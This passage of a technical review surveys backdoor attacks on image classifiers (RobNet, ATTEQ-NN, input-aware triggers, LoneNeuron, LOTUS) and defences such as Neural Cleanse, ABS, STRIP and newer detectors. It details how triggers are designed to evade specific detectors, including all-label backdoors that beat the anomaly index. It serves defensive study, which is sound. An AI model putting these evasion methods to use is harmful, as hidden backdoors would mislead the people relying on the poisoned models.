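The work ran on a laptop. For the face-recognition model, computing the trigger took less than 13 minutes and retraining less than four hours, but constructing the substitute images took about three and a half days. An attacker who has real training images can skip that step.

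The backdoor still had an effect after Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the age model to recognise gender. The retrained model was 76.2% accurate on ordinary faces and 56.0% accurate on faces with the trigger. A gender model built from a clean age model scored 76.7% and 74.8% respectively.

They suggest that a defender could count how often a model gives each label when it is wrong. A clean face-recognition model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the labels, but the backdoored model gave the target label more often than the others. It isn't clear whether the images in this count had the trigger on them. If they did, the check is of little use to someone who doesn't know the trigger. An attacker who used many target labels would also spread the excess wrong answers over all of them.

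### RobNet

*Defense-Resistant Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Outsourced Cloud Environment* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds on this method to make a backdoor that survives a customer's checks. Its attack, RobNet, selects neurons with large activations as well as large weights. A large activation is evidence that real images can move the neuron, which was missing in the example with neuron B. Choosing active neurons also helps the backdoor survive pruning, because defenders usually prune neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) is also designed to survive defenses, and it ranks neurons by how hard they are to prune and how little their weights change in retraining.

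RobNet also stamps the trigger at several places in the image. Guo and colleagues explain in their survey that a backdoor can stop working if its pattern moves slightly, which may easily happen when somebody photographs a real object. Training with several locations makes the backdoor less dependent on the trigger's position. RobNet can have several triggers, which lead to the same label or to different ones.

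Gong and colleagues tested RobNet on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 against four defences: pruning; Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for each label; and STRIP and ABS, both explained below. They report that RobNet had a higher ASR and resisted the defences better than BadNets and Hidden Backdoors, an attack whose poisoned training images look correctly labelled. Much the same group retested RobNet the following year for a new attack. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *ATTEQ-NN* (2022), measured these success rates:

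| Dataset and poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojaning attack | RobNet | ATTEQ-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 10.00% | 11.82% | 32.70% | 44.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 3% | 10.34% | 12.28% | 65.79% | 86.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.93% | 97.09% | 95.62% | 97.29% |
| GTSRB, 0.5% | 46.52% | 47.50% | 56.99% | 93.30% |
| GTSRB, 1% | 96.25% | 96.65% | 98.84% | 96.75% |

The trojaning attack is never much better than BadNets here, so choosing a neuron by its weights seems to help little once the attacker has training data. RobNet is clearly better at low poisoning rates, which suggests that activations are more useful than weights for choosing a neuron, although RobNet differs in other ways too.

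There are two reasons to be careful with this table. First, BadNets looks unusually weak. At a poisoning rate of 3%, it did far worse on CIFAR-10 than Wang and colleagues' white square did at 0.2%. Gong and colleagues inject the backdoor by retraining a clean model, which may explain part of the gap. Second, RobNet's ASR and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 5% match those of a stripped-down ATTEQ-NN with a single square in the bottom-right corner to two decimal places, so the comparison may have left out RobNet's multiple locations.

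### STRIP and other tests of RobNet

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends each incoming image with $N$ different clean images and gives the blends to the model. If $p_{n,k}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$ for blend $n$, the average entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{n,k}\log p_{n,k}$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it puts most of it on one. Blending an ordinary image with others usually raises the entropy. A strong trigger still forces the target label after blending, so unusually low entropy is a warning sign.

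Using several triggers does not by itself protect a backdoor from STRIP, because the defender tests each image separately. An all-to-all backdoor is more likely to escape, because its label depends on the true class of the image, which STRIP's blending obscures.

In the tests by Gong and colleagues, STRIP separated clean from triggered images for BadNets and the trojaning attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It failed to do so for RobNet because the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped. STRIP also failed against ATTEQ-NN, which Gong and colleagues attribute to a trigger that is faint and scattered over the image. RobNet's trigger is easy to see, so STRIP's failure there needs another explanation. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect RobNet, which they attribute to its multiple triggers, and RobNet kept a high ASR after pruning.

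Other defences worked much better against RobNet. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. It cut RobNet's ASR from 95.62% to 10.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.51% to 5.36% on GTSRB, while lowering clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. MNTD, a classifier that learns to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, identified RobNet on all the datasets. It requires a lot of computation, though, because Gong and colleagues had to train 4,096 example networks for each dataset.

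*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports that its detector, which looks for unusual internal activity, also separated RobNet's triggered images from clean ones on CIFAR-10, whether the triggers shared a label or had different labels. Deciding whether the model as a whole had a backdoor was harder. Beatrix gives each label a score and uses an anomaly index, which measures how far a score lies from the median of all labels in units of typical spread. If the attacker has targeted more than half the labels, the median comes from a targeted label, and the index may fail. With eight triggers, the targeted labels still had much higher raw scores than the other labels, so a defender could notice the backdoor by looking at those scores directly.

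### ATTEQ-NN and the position of the trigger

RobNet improves the choice of neuron. ATTEQ-NN instead improves the choice of mask, using a separate network to estimate which pixels matter most for recognising the target class and placing the trigger there. Gong and colleagues then alternate between improving the trigger and retraining the model, with a penalty for visible changes to the image. Every second round of retraining uses only clean images, which keeps the model close to an ordinary one.

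With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, moving the pixel from the corner to the position selected by the attention network raised ASR from 44.89% to 55.63%. Alternately improving the trigger and the model raised it to 81.33%. Position mattered much less with a four-by-four trigger, where the same move raised ASR from 95.62% to 98.10%.

Gong and colleagues also planted three, five or seven triggers in one model, each with its own label. The average ASR stayed between 95% and 96% on CIFAR-10 but was about 74% on larger photographs of flowers.

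ATTEQ-NN survived NAD, the defence that had removed RobNet, with an ASR of 99.19% on CIFAR-10 and 90.14% on GTSRB. MNTD missed it in some cases but caught versions trained without the clean-only rounds, so those rounds probably help to hide it. When 50 volunteers were asked which of two pictures had a trigger, their accuracy was close to chance for ATTEQ-NN's pictures, but they usually spotted RobNet's.

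### Searching for the neuron instead of the trigger

If a trigger works by activating one neuron, that neuron stays in the model, where a defender can test it directly. Cheng, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that backdoors disproportionately raise the peak values in a network's activation maps, and they used these peaks to choose which neurons to prune. But a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot find the neuron just by waiting for it to fire.

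*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors by setting neuron values directly. It runs the model on a clean image and records every neuron's value. It then varies one neuron's value, holds the others in the same layer fixed, and measures each label's score. In a backdoored model, changing one neuron may raise the target label's score far above all the others, whatever the image shows.

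Let $Z_k(x)$ be the score of label $k$ on image $x$, and $Z_k(x;a)$ the score after the defender sets neuron $n$ to the value $a$. ABS calculates how far the neuron can raise each label on the least favourable image from another class:

$$\ell_k(n)=\min_{x:\,y\neq k}\Big[\max_a Z_k(x;a)-Z_k(x)\Big]$$

It ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest $\ell_k(n)$. The minimum excludes neurons that affect only some images. The gap excludes neurons for features that several classes share, since these neurons raise the outputs for several labels together.

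A suspicious neuron may still represent a real feature, so ABS next tries to reconstruct a trigger. It searches for a small pattern that excites the neuron while leaving its neighbours nearly unchanged, then tests the pattern on images it did not use in the search. Such a pattern is easier to find for a planted neuron. Ordinary neurons' activations tend to change together, but a trigger that works on any image has to change the planted neuron's activation fairly independently of the others.

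Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with one image per label. The patterns that it recovered from backdoored models usually worked on 90% to 100% of test images, and on 77% in the worst case. On three models made with the earlier trojaning attack they worked every time. (Yingqi Liu is the first author of both papers.)

Some clean models also looked suspicious. In two of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models of one type, a recovered pattern forced a label on 80% of the images. Some of these patterns resembled antlers and produced the label "deer". The patterns were natural features that the model relied on too heavily, and an attacker could exploit them without planting a backdoor. ABS also scanned 30 downloaded models whose history was unknown. In one, a pattern made the model classify 88.1% of test faces as aged 25 to 32, while none of the 14 comparable models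 exceeded 57%. That model was faulty and may have been tampered with.

ABS probably needs fewer images than Neural Cleanse. The paper reports a large advantage for ABS, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the two methods were scored differently. For example, on pixel triggers in one type of CIFAR-10 model, with one image per label, the patterns ABS recovered had an average success rate of 98%, while Neural Cleanse found the right target label 22% of the time. With the full training set, Neural Cleanse found it 67% of the time.

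### When a backdoor escapes ABS

ABS works when each target label has one trigger, the trigger makes the model assign that label to any image, and exciting one neuron is enough to raise the label's score. Liu, Lee and colleagues tried to break the last condition by training backdoored models with an extra penalty that made the neurons in a layer behave alike, or that made activations on triggered images resemble those on clean ones. ABS still found every backdoor in models whose clean accuracy had fallen by no more than about three points, but it had to examine the 40 most suspicious neurons instead of 10.

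Spreading the backdoor may have failed because of how the neurons combined. Suppose the target label's score rises with the sum of two neurons. A defender can then make up for one neuron by raising the other far enough, at least in the stimulation step. Reconstructing the trigger might still fail, because no real image may push the neuron that far. If the score instead rises with the smaller of the two values, raising one neuron has no effect while the other is at zero, and a test of single neurons in that layer finds nothing. So an attacker has to make the neurons depend on one another, because just spreading the backdoor across them may not be enough.

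Testing groups of neurons would help, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Liu, Lee and colleagues can extend ABS to several neurons, but they have no general way to choose which ones to test together. Even the single-neuron version took about five hours on a large face-recognition model.

Some of the arrangements from the previous section cause trouble for ABS even without deliberate spreading. ABS does not cover triggers that work only in combination. In an all-to-all backdoor, a trigger raises a given label only for images of one class, so the minimum in the formula can be close to zero even for a planted neuron. Liu, Lee and colleagues had some success with triggers aimed at a single class, but needed more images and got more false alarms. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*,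 Liu's dissertation on the trojaning attack and ABS, adds a method for complex triggers that compares their features with natural ones.

RobNet can use a neuron that already responds to genuine images of the target class, and such a neuron is hard to distinguish from one that detects a natural feature such as antlers. If a model has several ordinary triggers, however, ABS needs to find only one of them to show that the model has a backdoor.

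## Triggers that change from one input to the next

RobNet stamps the same pattern at several places in an image. Other attackers also vary the pattern, or compute a new one for every image. Most of these triggers are called "dynamic", but papers use the word differently. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses it for random patterns at random positions, while *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses it only for triggers specific to one image. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) applies it to WaNet, which warps every image in the same way, so only the resulting pixel changes differ between images. In the ten-trigger experiments of Li, He and colleagues, "Dynamic" names a single attack.

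"Polymorphic" is less common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *LoneNeuron*, use it for an attack that can produce many different triggers for the same image. In the broader sense used so far, the word covers five designs. A detector can only look for what stays the same from one triggered image to the next, and that differs a great deal between them:

| Design | What changes | What stays the same | Does a trigger made for one image work on others? |
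|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pattern | position | the pattern | yes |
| Random or generated patterns | pixels and position | a small square in one of a few places | yes |
| Input-aware trigger | the whole pattern | the rule that computes it from the image | rarely |
| LoneNeuron | the altered pixels | a string of bits inside the network | almost never |
| LOTUS | which of several patches works | the patch for each group of images | mainly within the same group |

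### A pattern that only moves

An ordinary fixed trigger is fragile. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a three-by-three square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. Moving the square two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the trigger, but brightening them did not.

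A defender can exploit this without knowing anything about the trigger. Flipping every incoming image left to right cut the ASR of a similar square trigger to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Shrinking each image by four pixels and padding it at random reduced the ASR about as much, but lowered clean accuracy by roughly three to four points. Flipping failed against a third-party attack whose trigger was symmetrical.

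The attacker can respond by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. With this training, the square kept an attack success rate of 100% under all these defences and also worked on printed pictures photographed from different distances.

But this training also makes the trigger easier to find. A network that accepts a pattern in many places accepts it in any one of them, so the defender can hold the position fixed and still find a patch that works on every image. (The developers of GangSweep, a detector covered later, tested it on a randomly placed trigger.)

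### Random and generated patterns

Salem and colleagues vary the pixels too. In their simplest attack, Random Backdoor, the attacker fills a small square with new random pixel values for each poisoned image and puts it in one of a few permitted positions. Their Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) replaces the random pixels with the output of a small network trained alongside the classifier. When there are several target labels, both attacks use the square's position to select the label, so each label needs its own part of the image. The conditional version, c-BaN, also gives the generator the target label as input, so triggers for different labels can share positions.

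All three attacks had an attack success rate of about 100% on MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10, even when every class was a target. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92%, compared with 92.4% for a clean network.

These "dynamic" triggers vary only to a limited extent. Most experiments allowed a trigger to appear in only four positions. Using sixteen positions also worked, but when a c-BaN trigger could appear anywhere, both attack success rate and clean accuracy dropped significantly. On MNIST, BaN's triggers looked nearly identical until Salem and colleagues added more randomness to the generator.

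The triggers are also reusable. If any square of noise in a permitted position forces the label on any image, then one such square works on every image. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all of these models as clean, even though a search for a single pattern should find such a trigger. Salem and colleagues offer two explanations, that the triggers are not static and that every label has a backdoor. The second probably matters more, at least for Neural Cleanse, which flags a model when one label is much easier to force than the others and so can miss an attack that makes every label easy to force.

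A later experiment supports this reading. In *LOTUS*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024) planted a "Dynamic" backdoor, apparently one of Salem and colleagues' attacks, with only one target label, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS detected it. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different networks.

The other defences had mixed results:

- MNTD, the trained classifier that also caught RobNet, did well at first. Of 50 such classifiers, 98% flagged Random Backdoor and c-BaN, and 74% flagged BaN. After Salem and colleagues trained c-BaN to fool a separate copy of MNTD, only one of the 50 flagged it.
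- STRIP failed for some target labels, after the attackers had halved the strength of the triggers.
- Februus, which finds the region that most influences the prediction and repaints it, cut the ASR only to between 72% and 82%. It cut a static trigger's ASR to 0.25%.
- Flipping the image left an ASR of 93.4% for Random Backdoor and 88.6% for c-BaN. That is what one would expect if almost any noise will do, since flipped noise is still noise.

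### A pattern computed for each image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) set out to make triggers that a defender cannot reuse. A generator network $g$ computes a pattern $g(x)$ for each image $x$. The attacker trains the generator and classifier together and keeps the generator.

Left alone, the generator would settle on one pattern for all images, because that is the easiest thing for the classifier to learn. The diversity loss discourages this. For two images $x$ and $x'$, it is

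$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}$$

If the images are 10 units apart, the loss is 5 when their patterns are 2 units apart and 100 when the patterns are only 0.1 units apart. The generator can therefore keep the loss low only by giving different images clearly different patterns.

Different patterns can still be interchangeable, as Salem and colleagues' squares are. To prevent that, Nguyen and Tran add what they call a cross-trigger test. Write $B(x,p)$ for image $x$ with pattern $p$ on it, $y$ for the true label and $t$ for the target label. During training, each image falls at random into one of three cases:

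$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}L\big(f(B(x,g(x))),\,t\big) & \text{the image has its own pattern}\\ L\big(f(B(x,g(x'))),\,y\big) & \text{the image has another image's pattern}\\ L\big(f(x),\,y\big) & \text{the image has no pattern}\end{cases}$$

The middle case trains the classifier to ignore a pattern that does not belong to the image. To get all three cases right, the classifier's output has to depend on whether the pattern matches the image.

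The resulting networks did this well, including on test images that neither network had seen before:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with another image's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

As the last column shows, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried a pattern made for another image, so a reused pattern could have produced the target label on at most about 12% of them. The attack also worked with all-to-all labels, with an ASR between 93% and 98.5%.

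Nguyen and Tran then removed the two additions, separately and together. Without the cross-trigger test, patterns made for one image worked on the others, and Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2, so varying the pattern was not enough to hide the backdoor from Neural Cleanse. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image, the classifier had to give the same triggered picture two different labels, and training failed. With both removed, the result was an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

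The complete attack stayed below Neural Cleanse's threshold on all three datasets. STRIP failed because blending a triggered image with another picture changes the content that the pattern has to match, so the backdoor does not activate and the entropy looks normal. Pruning did not remove the backdoor without damaging the network. Heatmaps of the network's attention spread over the whole image and did not single out the trigger.

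### One code, many pixel patterns

Unlike every attack above, LoneNeuron requires the attacker to change the code that defines the network. Seven added lines insert one neuron just after the first layer. The neuron takes one low-order bit from each of a set of selected numbers in that layer's output and compares the resulting string with a secret one, usually 32 bits long. If every bit matches, the neuron alters the layer's output enough to force the target label.

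Many small changes to an image produce the same 32 bits. The attacker tries random changes until one works, and can find 1,000 different triggers for one image in about two seconds or less on an ordinary desktop computer. On most datasets, no pixel changes by more than 3 of its 256 brightness levels. When people compared pairs of images, they marked 4.5% of the triggered images as different from the originals, and also marked 4.3% of exact copies as different.

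The attack had a 100% success rate on every image classifier that Liu, Li and colleagues tested, with no loss of clean accuracy. In speech recognition, it changed about 75% of the targeted words. Several such neurons, each with its own code and label, worked without interfering with one another.

The code stays constant here, but a search through pixels has almost no chance of finding it. The neuron responds only when all 32 bits match, so 31 correct bits activate it no more than zero do, and a method that improves its guess in small steps has no signal to follow. An ordinary image has about a one in four billion chance of matching by accident. Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 1.585, which counts as clean. Liu, Li and colleagues even ran ABS directly on the correct neuron, but the neuron's value stayed at zero. STRIP and MNTD also failed to detect the backdoor.

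Cruder methods had more effect. JPEG compression destroyed about 90% of the triggers, although the attacker could keep trying until one survived. Februus lowered the ASR to 77.68% on CIFAR-10 when its repainted region overlapped the altered pixels. Retraining all the layers disabled the backdoor, because the first layer's output no longer produced the right bits. On ImageNet, however, retraining with 35,000 images reduced accuracy by 3% to 15%.

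The neuron is also constant, and anyone who reads the code can see it, though people may read the code less often than they should. In a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues, 44.6% of machine learning researchers and 21.8% of practitioners said they would inspect a third-party model's source code by hand. Seven engineers who saw the altered code thought it looked normal, but a reviewer of the paper noticed some unexplained constants in it. A defender can avoid the extra neuron by loading only the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the architecture, which has no place for it.

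### A secret division of the images

LOTUS uses simple patches, as earlier attacks did, but hides which patch works on which images. The attacker chooses one class to attack, divides its images into groups, and gives each group its own single-coloured patch. Each patch is meant to work only on its own group. The attacker can group the images by a visible attribute, such as a bird's species, or by clustering internal features, which produces groups with no obvious meaning to a person.

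When Cheng, Tao and colleagues used ordinary poisoning to give each of four groups of images its own patch, the network learned to assign the target label to images with any of the patches. To make each patch work only on its own group, they used trigger focusing, which adds correctly labelled training images that have either a wrong patch or the right patch together with a wrong one. With four groups, this requires six extra patch combinations per group instead of all 14 possible ones.

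| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Right patch | One wrong patch | Several patches | Neural Cleanse anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | 98.80% | 97.86% | 97.88% | 5.338 |
| Wrong patches added | 94.20% | 18.95% | 73.88% | 2.161 |
| Trigger focusing | 91.40% | 14.15% | 0.02% | 1.156 |

As with the input-aware attack, Neural Cleanse failed only after the triggers had stopped working on the wrong images. In the middle row, the network had mostly learned to reject a single wrong patch but still scored just above the detection threshold of 2.

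Across four datasets, the right patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of between 89% and 96.5%, but between 11% and 20% on images from classes the attacker had not chosen.

Each patch is fixed, so a defender with images from only one group could search for that group's patch in the usual way. But a clean set normally mixes the groups. With four equal groups and the success rates in the bottom row, even a perfectly recovered patch would work on only about a third of the chosen class, so the defender could easily mistake it for an ordinary weakness. Cheng, Tao and colleagues also let the defender divide the images before searching, and report that guessing the right division was too difficult.

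They compared several attacks on the same type of CIFAR-10 network, each with one source class and one target label, and gave the detectors 100 clean images from the source class:

| Detector | Dynamic | Input-aware | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | detected | missed | missed |
| Pixel | detected | missed | missed |
| ABS | detected | missed | missed |
| FeatRE | not reported | detected | missed |

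Pixel, like Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a trigger in the image, while FeatRE searches the network's internal features. FeatRE's success against the input-aware attack suggests that triggered images share some internal features even when they share no pixel pattern. Images triggered by LOTUS seem to lack these shared features too.

A backdoor that is hard to find may still be easy to remove. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data, which doesn't require finding a trigger, cut the input-aware attack's success rate from 99.65% to 2.78%. The same fine-tuning left LOTUS with a success rate of 46.90%.

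### Detecting the backdoor without one universal pattern

Most trigger searches look for a single pattern that forces a label on nearly every image. Such a pattern exists for a moving trigger and for Salem and colleagues' random squares, so a search can find it unless something else hides it, such as a backdoor for every label. In the input-aware attack, LoneNeuron and LOTUS, the attacker ensures that no planted trigger works on nearly every image, so more clean images or a longer search would not help. Any pattern the search still returns is probably an ordinary weakness of the network.

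One response is to examine each input separately. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), attacks with non-reusable triggers prompted much of the work on such checks. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe a recent check called TRIM. It divides an image into regions, repaints one region at a time, and treats a region as suspicious if repainting it changes the model's answer. It then repaints all the suspicious regions and classifies the result. TRIM needs neither the model's weights nor any clean images, and because it searches each image separately, it does not require the trigger to work on other images.

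Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on dynamic, input-aware and multi-trigger attacks, among others, and report an attack success rate as low as 1.16%. That is the best result, so it doesn't show how well TRIM handles the input-aware attack. TRIM skips large regions to avoid erasing the main object, so it could miss a trigger that covers much of the image. It could also miss triggers when an image contains several. If either of two triggers is enough to force the label, repainting one doesn't change the predicted label, so TRIM flags neither.

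Another response is to look for the backdoor's effect on the last layer, whatever the trigger looks like. That layer computes a score for each label $i$ from the internal features $h$:

$$z_i = w_i^{\top}h+b_i$$

The target label must get the highest score on every triggered image. Training tends to achieve this partly by changing that label's weights $w_i$ or its constant $b_i$, and the label may then score highest too often on other inputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this called HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last layers and checks whether one label gets unusually strong responses. HTell identified 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones. The 21 attack types included the input-aware attack and LOTUS, but these overall rates do not show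 how well HTell did against either.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which examines the final layer's weights directly. It detected 97.17% of over 5,000 backdoored models, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model. DFBScanner combines several measurements because no single one was reliable. Some backdoors raised the target label's average weight, some raised its bias term, and others changed only the spread of the weights.

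None of the earlier detectors in the DFBScanner comparison found more than about 64% of the backdoored models. The results for HTell and DFBScanner suggest that changing the trigger's appearance usually does little to hide its effect on the output. The detectors' own developers reported these results, though, and an attacker who knows about such a test can train a model to evade it, as Salem and colleagues did with MNTD. Neither method could find LoneNeuron by examining the final layer, because inserting the extra neuron leaves all the original weights unchanged.

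## Searching for one trigger per label, and what the search misses

A defender with a finished model has no triggered images to examine, but can use the model to work out what a trigger might look like. This method, called trigger inversion, searches for a small change that makes the model give a particular label to any clean image. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that many later detectors build on or are compared with. It runs one search per label, then checks whether any label needed an unusually small change.

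### The smallest mask for each label

Suppose a traffic-sign model labels any picture with a four-by-four white square as "stop". Changing 16 pixels is then enough to turn any sign into a stop sign. If "speed limit" has no backdoor, turning every sign into "speed limit" should take a much larger change, because a single pattern has to override the features of all the other classes. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that sends images from all other classes to label $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of a planted trigger with target label $t$. Wang, Yao and colleagues expect that

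$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_i$$

The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition, since the planted trigger is itself a change that produces the target label. The right-hand inequality is an assumption about the other labels.

To estimate each $\delta_i$, Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask controls how far the pattern replaces the image:

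$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, a value of 1 replaces it, and a value of 0.1 keeps 90% of the original. For each label $i$, gradient descent then looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x} L\big(f(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,i\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the altered images receive label $i$. In the second, $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask values, so minimising it favours triggers that change few pixels. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that the candidate trigger still causes the model to assign label $i$ to more than 99% of the clean images.

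Searching for a trigger took 14.6 seconds per label on a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the suspicious ones, plus a random sample for comparison, cut the total to 1.3 hours.

For networks with a white square as the trigger, the recovered patch appeared in the right place and was usually a little smaller than the original. On GTSRB its mask size was 14.7, against 16 for the planted square. The match was much worse for two face-recognition models made with the trojaning attack. Their planted triggers had sizes of 3,481 and 3,598, but the search returned patterns of 311 and 574 in other parts of the image. These patterns still activated the backdoor, so trigger inversion can expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

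### When a mask counts as abnormally small

Once every label has a mask size $s_i$, Neural Cleanse looks for an outlier. It first calculates the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median, and then gives each label an anomaly index:

$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\,\big|s_i-\operatorname{median}_j s_j\big|,\qquad \text{index}_i=\frac{\big|s_i-\operatorname{median}_j s_j\big|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

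The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as the standard deviation of a normal distribution. A label is suspicious if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose an invented model has ten labels, with mask sizes of 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 92, 101, 97 and 12. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 3, 1 and 86, and their median is 5. Neural Cleanse flags the last label, which has an index of $86/(1.4826\times5)$, or about 11.6, while no other label's index reaches 2.

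Now suppose that every label has a backdoor and the mask sizes are 12, 15, 11, 14, 13, 16, 12, 14, 15 and 13. The median is 13.5 and the MAD is 1.5. The smallest mask, 11, has an index of $2.5/(1.4826\times1.5)$, or about 1.1, so Neural Cleanse flags nothing. All ten masks are about as small as the one flagged in the first model, but none is unusually small compared with the others.

An attacker does not have to target every label to get this result. The middle rows of this table change some of the sizes in the first example:

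| Backdoored labels | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 92, 101, 97, 12 | 98 | 5 | 11.6 |
| 4 of 10 | 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 15, 13, 14, 12 | 91.5 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 5 of 10 | 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 16, 15, 13, 14, 12 | 52 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 of 10 | 12, 15, 11, 14, 13, 16, 12, 14, 15, 13 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, each with one target label, and all had an index above 3. The matching clean networks were all below 2. In the backdoored model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that were not targets. A fixed threshold makes such errors likely when there are many labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels, or 29 of the 1,283, would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance.

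### What the shortcut assumption requires

Li and colleagues, who trained the ten-trigger networks, call the easy route to a target label a "shortcut". The shortcut assumption is that a backdoor makes one label much easier to reach than the rest. For Neural Cleanse to work, one small change must send images of every class to the target label, and most other labels must have no such change.

The first invented model meets both conditions. In the second, every label is easy to reach from every class, but the model has no ordinary labels for comparison. A defender with a clean model for the same task would see that masks of about 13 are suspiciously small, because the normal size is about 100. The anomaly index compares labels only with others in the same model, so it cannot detect this.

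An all-to-all backdoor with a single trigger breaks the other condition. Its trigger turns a 2 into a 3 and a 3 into a 4, so for label 3 it works only on pictures of 2s. With ten equally common classes, those pictures are about 11% of the images the search has to convert, and Neural Cleanse requires more than 99%. The search therefore has to find some other, probably much larger, change for every label. The masks may all be large instead of all small, but again none stands out.

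Wang, Yao and colleagues assumed that most labels would be clean, because an attacker who planted many backdoors would risk detection. Their own experiments weaken this argument, since three of their four kinds of model could hold a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy, and adding more backdoored labels made detection harder. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trigger. The method could handle up to 3 backdoored labels out of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 in one face-recognition model and 375 of 1,283 in the other. These limits are all below half the labels, probably because real mask sizes vary more than the invented ones.

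Only the outlier test failed on the GTSRB models. The search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored label, and all of those masks were smaller than the masks of the clean labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered patterns, or repair every label whether or not the test flags it. Their repair retrains the model on images that carry the recovered trigger but have correct labels. When all 43 labels had a backdoor, repairing all of them lowered the average ASR to 2.83%.

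For all-to-all backdoors, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, provide a direct test with one trigger per model. They paired each class with a target at random instead of using the next class. The table gives the share of models that Neural Cleanse flagged (Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet):

| Models | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| All-to-one | 55% | 85% | 85% |
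| All-to-all | 30% | 35% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged a smaller share of the all-to-all models than of the clean ones, so a flag was no evidence of an all-to-all backdoor. Its all-to-one result is also weak. In half of those models, the trigger was a large, faint X across the whole image, and Neural Cleanse is designed for small patches.

A defender can look for all-to-all backdoors by searching each pair of source and target classes, for example by using only pictures of 2s to find a trigger that makes the model label them as 3s. Wang, Yao and colleagues found a backdoor between two MNIST digits this way. Searching every pair takes 90 searches instead of 10 for ten classes, and 1,806 instead of 43 for GTSRB.

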